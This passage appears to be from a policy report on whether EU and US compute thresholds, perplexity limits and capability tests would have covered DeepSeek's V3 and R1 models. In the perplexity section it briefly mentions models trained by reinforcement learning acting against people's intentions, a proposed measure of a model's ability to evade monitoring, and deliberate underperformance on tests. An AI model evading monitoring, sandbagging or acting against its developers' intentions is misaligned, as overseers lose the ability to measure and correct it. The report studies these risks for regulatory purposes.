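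Another way would be to add up the compute people spend using the model. R1 would have reached 10^25 after about five billion long answers. That total depends on the model's popularity rather than its abilities, and no one could calculate it because thousands of people run their own copies. Osogami adds that companies can split a task among many copies of a model or reuse stored results, so it isn't clear where one run of inference ends. He would rather limit how many steps an AI agent may take without human approval, regardless of the compute that went into it. That rule would apply to R1 only once someone built an agent with it.

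In a second paper, *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a trained model. Commercial providers already have the technology for fifteen of them. None would be adequate against a state that wanted to evade the rules, and Ansari's ratings of these methods cover models that large companies serve, not copies that people run themselves. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so people can run their own copies, which these methods handle worst.

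### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

The newest alternative came from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published an essay arguing that AI companies should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training better predictors and then making use of the intelligence that results. The usual form of the measure is the logarithm:

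log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token).

Lower scores are better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to over 45%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a score of around 0.68 to 0.7, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%.

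He proposed that companies agree not to exceed a certain score until they can understand and monitor their models better. He didn't say where the first limit should be. This would be a voluntary limit on development rather than a legal class with extra duties, but a legislator could use the same measure to define such a class.

Measuring perplexity addresses the part of the DeepSeek problem that comes from efficient pre-training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, so it reflects improvements in design and data as well as added compute. V3 predicted ordinary text almost as well as Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. A threshold set between their compute levels would separate the two models, though almost any perplexity threshold would treat them alike. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)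 quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Outsiders can also measure the perplexity of a model they can download, but not its training compute.

Pre-training perplexity does not distinguish R1 from V3, because DeepSeek made both from the same base model, yet R1 scores almost seven points higher on Epoch AI's index. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection about OpenAI's models on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that pre-training loss, another name for log-perplexity, does not account for reinforcement learning.

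*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own data show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog that follows AI closely. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 during this period, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came after pre-training, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Pre-training started to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

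In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the same effect in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models were equally good, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate among the best open models overall. If the result also holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

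Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing the training so that the perplexity score gets worse but the model doesn't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch obvious tricks but might struggle with subtle ones. They still support the proposal as a first step that companies could improve. A compute count is harder to distort in this way, because a developer that wants a lower number has to use fewer operations or lie about how many it used.

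Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, which makes Anthropic's models look better than they are. This seems fixable, since Ivanov adjusted for it, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts.

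Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. This route can take little compute. R1's extra training used about 5% as much as V3's training, so a developer at the pre-training limit could have made the same improvement without exceeding it.

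Kaplan would keep perplexity and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Of these, overall capability would have separated R1 from V3. DeepSeek could have calculated V3's training compute before starting the run, but it could have measured R1's overall capability only once R1 existed.

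## What did the European Union do about its threshold?

The European Commission acknowledged in spring 2025 that DeepSeek had exposed a weakness in the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it appears not to have changed the threshold. Its public notices on the start of enforcement in August 2026 mentioned neither a new threshold nor the designation of any model below the existing one.

### Reasons to raise it and reasons to lower it

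Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, gave a statement on DeepSeek to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which published it in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. He said companies had probably trained "large numbers of models" with more compute than the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. He added that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could also designate a model because of its capabilities.

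Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of models above it. But no model was known to exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024, so a tenfold increase would have left the class empty for a while. It would also have put V3 and R1 at about 4% of the threshold instead of 40%. Lowering the threshold far enough to include a model as good as R1 would have also brought in many weaker models, such as Llama 3 70B.

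The political climate favoured raising the threshold, which would fit Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's promise to "cut red tape" for AI. Pinsent Masons pointed out that she had made this promise after criticism from the American vice-president, JD Vance, and from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

Raising the threshold would also help at least one European company. LexisNexis reported Epoch AI's estimates that the models above the threshold included Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, as well as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral Large 2 scored lower than V3 on Epoch AI's capability index. A higher threshold could therefore have freed a weaker French model from the safety duties and still not covered the stronger Chinese ones.

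### What the outside experts proposed

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, assembled 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to work on how to classify models. They produced six studies. The Commission announced the collection in October 2025 and said the work had informed its July guidelines, though the studies give the experts' views and not the Commission's.

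One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) by Alexander Erben and colleagues, recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It shares its main title and one author, Lennart Heim, with the 2024 paper that defends compute as an initial filter.

Erben and colleagues cite V3 and R1 as the latest examples of falling compute requirements. They accept that this trend is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities. But they think a compute threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models. There are also reasons to let the threshold rise, since a regulator can assess only a limited number of models and society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year.

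Under Erben and colleagues' proposal, V3 and R1 would be covered only if the Commission designated them. They write that the threshold "does not need to be perfect" because the Commission can also designate models. They also recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They intend this check to catch false reports, but it would also have identified V3 as a candidate for designation.

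Some of their evidence was soon out of date. They cite an outside estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute, but the GPU hours DeepSeek published in September 2025 suggest about 5%. They admit they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, took a different approach and designed a test that doesn't use compute at all. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models. They treat this sum as a measure of general capability:

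score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25.

G, P, M and H are the fractions of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set) and HumanEval that the model gets right. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model, which the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example of a reference model.

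V3 would almost certainly have passed that version of the test. Its scores of 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond contribute 3.91 points, so it would need another 2.33 from the other two benchmarks, and 55% on each would be enough. V3's base model scored 65.2% on HumanEval before any fine-tuning, and V3 solved 90.2% of MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems. Based on the results CAISI measured for R1, R1 would need only about 37% on each of the other two benchmarks.

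But the outcome depends on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention o1 as another possibility. V3 would almost certainly fail against o1, because it was nearly 17 points behind on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the largest weight. R1 was only four points behind and might pass or fail. The example also omits two of the proposed benchmarks, which test longer practical work in software and machine-learning engineering. The full test would probably have been harder for R1 to pass, because it was weak at this kind of work.

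Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the pass mark every six months, so V3 would soon have dropped out of the class. They expect concern for reputation to discourage companies from making their models do badly on purpose, since a low score suggests a poor product. With an open model such as R1, the regulator could also run the tests itself.

### A review without a decision

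The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. According to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), it wanted to answer complaints about the burden of the law and make the rules clearer. In its April consultation document, which Open Future (2025) has posted, the Commission had promised to explain how to estimate training compute. The guidelines explained this in detail, but the Commission kept the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, even though Regnier had already said that compute needed benchmarks alongside it.

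A decision on the threshold seemed close. On 30 July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models, also supported a revision. The Commission could change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, and preferred to keep the change separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

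In February 2026, an internal Commission document set priorities for the year's secondary legislation. The review of the compute threshold was among them, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The criteria for designating models with systemic risk were given lower priority, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis added that the items not prioritized might still follow that year.

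The Commission can still designate models without new criteria, because the Act already lists some. But working on the threshold before the criteria did little to solve the problem DeepSeek had raised. No single compute threshold could include V3 without also including many weaker models, while better criteria would have made it easier to designate an efficient model individually.

By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, which reflected the technology of 2023, when negotiators had agreed on it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that "tens of models" were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

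The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 to simplify how the EU implements it. The Commission had wanted to keep the threshold separate from this kind of reform.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, impose fines, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a national regulator worried about R1 can't classify it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

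The start of enforcement changed less than these powers suggest, because the AI Office had begun "technical compliance dialogues" with companies the year before. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the Office's preferred tool, with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

The Commission doesn't give a count of models above the threshold in either of its notices. Epoch AI's list of 33 is a minimum, because it covers only publicly disclosed models and many companies don't publish their training compute. The Commission should know more, since companies have had to notify it of such models since August 2025, but it doesn't report in either notice how many have done so.

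Even 33 models would be a lot for the available staff. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, about one for each model on the list. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission is seeking outside help from scientists and specialised AI safety firms. The staff shortage strengthens the case for a higher threshold. It also makes designation harder, because the Commission itself has to find and assess the models it designates.

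Alerts from the Act's scientific panel should make this easier. But in early August 2026, 18 months after DeepSeek released R1, the panel of 60 independent experts had only "recently held its first meeting", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Would R1 have qualified for designation?

To designate R1, the Commission would have had to find that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists what it must consider:

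| Criterion | R1 | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active | Mostly for |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens, plus about 805,000 fine-tuning examples | For |
| Training compute, cost or time | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.9 million GPU hours | Against |
| Kinds of input and output | Text only | Little effect |
| Benchmarks | Close to o1 | Strongly for |
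| Autonomy and use of tools | Weak in software and security tests | Against |
| Registered business users in the EU | Not established | Could be decisive |
| Registered end-users | Not established | Probably for |

R1 had more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but used far fewer on each token. The annex does not specify whether to count all parameters or only the active ones. The total is more relevant if the criterion is meant to indicate how much a model can store, but the active count is a better guide to how much computation it does. DeepSeek's data set was about as large as Meta's. Its quality is harder to judge because DeepSeek published little about how it chose the text.

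The low training compute and cost of V3 and R1 both count against designation. At $2 per GPU hour, training the two models cost about $5.9 million, compared with the tens of millions of euros that the Commission associates with its threshold. But designation exists for models below the threshold, so treating low compute as decisive would make little sense.

The benchmarks are the best argument for designation, since o1 was the only public model ahead of R1 when R1 was released. R1 would also have passed Hobbhahn and colleagues' example test with GPT-4o as the reference.

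Autonomy is R1's main weakness as a candidate for designation. The European Commission says in an answer on AI agents that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. R1 did badly on CAISI's software-repair and hacking tests, which depend on both.

Other tests suggested that R1 was easy to misuse. CSIS cites the American security firm Enkrypt AI, which found R1 to be 11 times more vulnerable than o1 to producing harmful content. This might have made designation seem more urgent, but it is poor evidence of capability, because a weak model can also lack safeguards.

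Reach could have settled the matter if R1 had passed the Act's mark of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission would have needed the number from DeepSeek, and it might have been incomplete because Microsoft also offered R1 through its cloud service and businesses that download the weights don't have to register with anyone. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which is in the experts' collection, proposes a way to measure reach. According to its abstract, some risks, such as those from biased answers, matter mainly when many people use a model.

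In January 2025 the case for designation would have been fairly strong on general capability, and the annex gives the Commission enough discretion to act on that basis. The case would have been much weaker if the Commission had focused on autonomous or cyber abilities. Pinsent Masons thought it "highly likely" that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation regardless of its compute.

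But the Act's rules for these models did not apply until 2 August 2025. By then OpenAI had released o3, and DeepSeek had updated R1 in May. GPT-5 came out later in August and scored about ten points higher than R1 on Epoch AI's index. So the original R1 was no longer close to the best model when the Commission could first have designated it. Even if the Commission had done so, DeepSeek would have had until August 2027 to comply, because R1 was already on the market.

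### DeepSeek's dealings with the AI Office

Little is publicly known about contacts between DeepSeek and the AI Office. CSIS reported in early 2025 that the company was not taking part in drafting the code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet their duties. American companies did take part, which CSIS saw as a chance to shape rules that DeepSeek would have to follow.

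According to Bertuzzi, most of the leading Western companies later signed the code, with Meta the main exception. The European Commission says "most of the relevant providers" have signed, but doesn't mention DeepSeek. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, and can show its compliance in other ways.

European regulators acted against DeepSeek over privacy in early 2025. CSIS lists requests for information from data protection authorities in Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands. Italy blocked the app within days of R1's release, after judging DeepSeek's answers to its request "totally insufficient". National authorities could move quickly because they enforce EU privacy law themselves. Blocking the app did not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded, and an order under the AI Act to withdraw R1 would not affect them either.

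The threshold matters more immediately for DeepSeek's V4-Pro than for R1, because V4-Pro came out in April 2026, after the duties began. It was probably trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. If so, DeepSeek has to notify the Commission and can't wait until 2027 to comply. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, V4-Pro would fall below it.

V4.1-Flash, the stronger model that DeepSeek released in September, is probably well below the current threshold. The Commission may therefore have to apply the safety duties to the weaker model, while V4.1-Flash is exempt unless the Commission designates it.

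## What did American lawmakers and officials conclude?

After DeepSeek, American lawmakers kept defining frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. V3 and R1 together used about 4% of that, so no American compute threshold would have covered them. California ordered a yearly review of its definition, but neither California nor New York gave officials the power to designate individual efficient models.

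The separate debate over export controls was about whether limiting China's supply of chips still holds back its AI companies. Evidence since R1 suggests that it does, although Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones.

### The threshold before DeepSeek

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on any model trained with more than that many integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. These were interim figures, which the Commerce Secretary was supposed to replace and then update regularly.

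The order also covered computing clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. V3's 2,048 chips could reach about 4% of that with 8-bit numbers. Even the 50,000 H100s that DeepSeek was rumoured to own would have fallen just short.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. He did so on the 20th, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Washington had not yet reacted to R1, so DeepSeek can't have been the reason.

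California had already tried to put the same figure into law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

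The bill's two main conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, corresponded to roughly the same training run. At V3's measured speed, 10^26 operations would take about 72 million GPU hours, or $144 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. V3 would have stayed outside the law however far the agency lowered the compute threshold, because its training cost $5.6 million. The fine-tuning rule would not have applied to R1 either, since V3 was not a covered model.

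Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, three months before V3 came out. He warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill targeted. V3 was a partial example, since it was a general-purpose model.

These rules would have left out GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as well, since lawmakers meant them for the next generation of models.

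### What California's experts advised

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. It sorts possible thresholds by what they measure:

- the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, including training compute
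- the model itself, such as its score on a test of hacking ability
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users

The experts recommend choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, for example, should test for that ability. But they also consider how early the result is known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute is known earliest. Test results come later, but other people can reproduce them.

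They conclude that a law should not rely on training compute alone, though it may work best as an initial filter because it is easy to apply. They object partly because developers are shifting towards inference compute and because distillation and synthetic data are hard to account for, two problems that R1 had made prominent. In public comments on the draft, some people defended compute thresholds and others wanted a firmer rejection of them, but everyone who discussed them accepted that they have serious flaws. The final version is more critical of relying on compute alone than the draft was.

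The report names DeepSeek in a different argument, against general thresholds based on developer size. It cites the company as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model. A headcount threshold could miss such a company and include a huge firm from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. This is a fair objection to headcount thresholds, but a weaker one to a threshold based on AI spending, which DeepSeek would probably have exceeded.

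### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA database's copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

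R1's total therefore includes V3's pre-training, but it is still only 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The disputes over what to count could matter under the EU threshold, but they don't change the result under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Adding DeepSeek's published experiments and its known parent models brings the total to at most 7% of that threshold. Even if final training runs made up as small a share of DeepSeek's research compute as they did of OpenAI's, the total would be 43% of the threshold.

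The law requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. These duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer with an efficient model below that threshold has none of them, however high its revenue.

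In its bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then said that frontier models are generally the ones that take the most compute to train. R1 was an exception, and the bill did not cover it.

The committee recognized that more efficient training could reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. An earlier version of the bill had also applied to some models below the compute threshold and had let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. The bill's sponsors dropped both provisions to answer opponents' objections. In the final law, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic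 risks and that this might require further legislation.

California followed its experts' advice only in part. They had suggested using compute as a first filter before closer examination, but SB 53 does not provide for examining models below its compute threshold. The EU, by contrast, can designate a model below its own threshold as posing systemic risk.

The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (SB 53) instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that "frontier model" applies to models that are at the frontier. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no finished report. Any change to the definitions would need a new law.

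Under the instructions for this review, the department should favour definitions that are simple, that let developers know before training whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify. Compute suits the first two criteria, but benchmarks suit the third.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, as the State Senate first passed it in 2025, explicitly covered distilled models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, and to any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

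V3's reported cost of $5.576 million exceeded the lower figure, but the clause also required the teacher to be a frontier model under the Act. V3's known teachers were DeepSeek's own models, all trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4o probably took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act would not have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had been proven to have copied it. The clause could have become more useful as more teachers passed 10^26 FLOP, though a regulator would have had to prove both the distillation and the teacher's compute.

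New York removed the clause before it could be tested, through an amendment that became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment also dropped the cost condition and adopted California's definition of a frontier model. The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue figure as California's law. New York is stricter than California about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, but looser about reviewing the definition. From 2028, a state office must publish a yearly report that includes recommended changes to the law, "if any".

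A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. It is the only one of these proposals that might have covered DeepSeek, depending on the assumed price of computing. V3's training cost exceeds $5 million at $2 per GPU hour, but not at prices below about $1.79.

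### Washington turns to capability

The federal government has since adopted a definition that doesn't depend on compute. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order calls for classified benchmarks to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". According to the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily ask the government to assess a model during development and give the government access to covered models.

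Critics of compute thresholds had asked for direct tests of this kind. Such a test would almost certainly have excluded R1 too, but for a better reason, since R1 did badly on CAISI's hacking exercises. Outsiders can't check a classified threshold, and a state could not easily copy it, although California's review has to take federal definitions into account.

According to EY, the proposed federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require audits, transparency reports and incident reports from frontier developers, and would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If it passed, its definition of a frontier developer would matter more than California's or New York's.

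| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Would it have covered V3 or R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | None for general models | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Over $100 million of compute | No |
| RAISE Act, first version (replaced) | 10^26 | Over $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | No |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
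| RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | None | Developer spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model | Possibly |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Classified test of cyber capability | Almost certainly not |

### Do chip controls still work?

Export controls on chips aim to keep compute from a rival, so they don't need a definition of a frontier model. Officials can think 10^26 operations is a poor definition and still support the controls. The Biden administration combined chip controls with a compute threshold in a rule it issued a week before R1 came out. The rule restricted exports of chips and of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

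Some analysts concluded from DeepSeek that U.S. export controls on chips were failing, or even helping China. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek showed the limits of the controls, because a chip shortage had given Chinese engineers a reason to get more out of fewer chips. If he is right, tighter controls could produce more efficient competitors and reduce American chip companies' sales.

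Lennart Heim of RAND and Gregory Allen of CSIS replied that V3 was a poor test of the export controls. The first rules, issued in October 2022, allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 to China, and the United States did not ban those sales until October 2023. If DeepSeek bought its H800s between those dates, as Nvidia's account implies, it trained V3 on chips that the early controls had failed to stop. The tighter rules would affect later models, as Chinese companies needed to replace their chips and buy more.

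Heim also argued that a company needs chips for much more than the final training run, and the spending figures for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax support this. A chip shortage may therefore harm experiments more than the final run. It also limits how many people a company can serve, and R1's long answers made this problem worse.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said in a 2024 interview that the chip embargo was the company's main constraint. His estimate that Chinese companies needed four times as much compute as foreign ones looks out of date after V3. But he could still be right about the chips, because an efficient company can also use more of them. DeepSeek's engineers later blamed regulatory constraints for the limited size of their cluster.

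The claim that the controls made DeepSeek efficient is partly right. DeepSeek sent data between chips during calculations to cope with the H800's slow connections. This saved time but didn't reduce the FLOP count. The small experts and the data that kept V3's FLOP count low would have been just as useful on unrestricted chips. A general chip shortage may have encouraged that work too, but American companies also have good reasons to save compute.

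Later evidence is mixed on whether a lack of chips holds Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released 16 months after V3, used only about three times as much compute, and CAISI judged it to be eight months behind the American frontier, as one would expect if the company were short of chips. At V3's speed, training a model at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take 20,000 H800s or H100s five months. But the smaller V4.1-Flash soon outperformed V4-Pro, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general benchmarks. Distillation may explain some of this progress. So may smuggling, if American officials are right that DeepSeek obtained H100s despite the ban. Progress made with smuggled chips would be a sign that the controls were badly enforced, and wouldn't show that chips had stopped mattering.

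American policy has not settled on either view. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to export the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, and in July it said it would grant them. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H800s used for V3, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.
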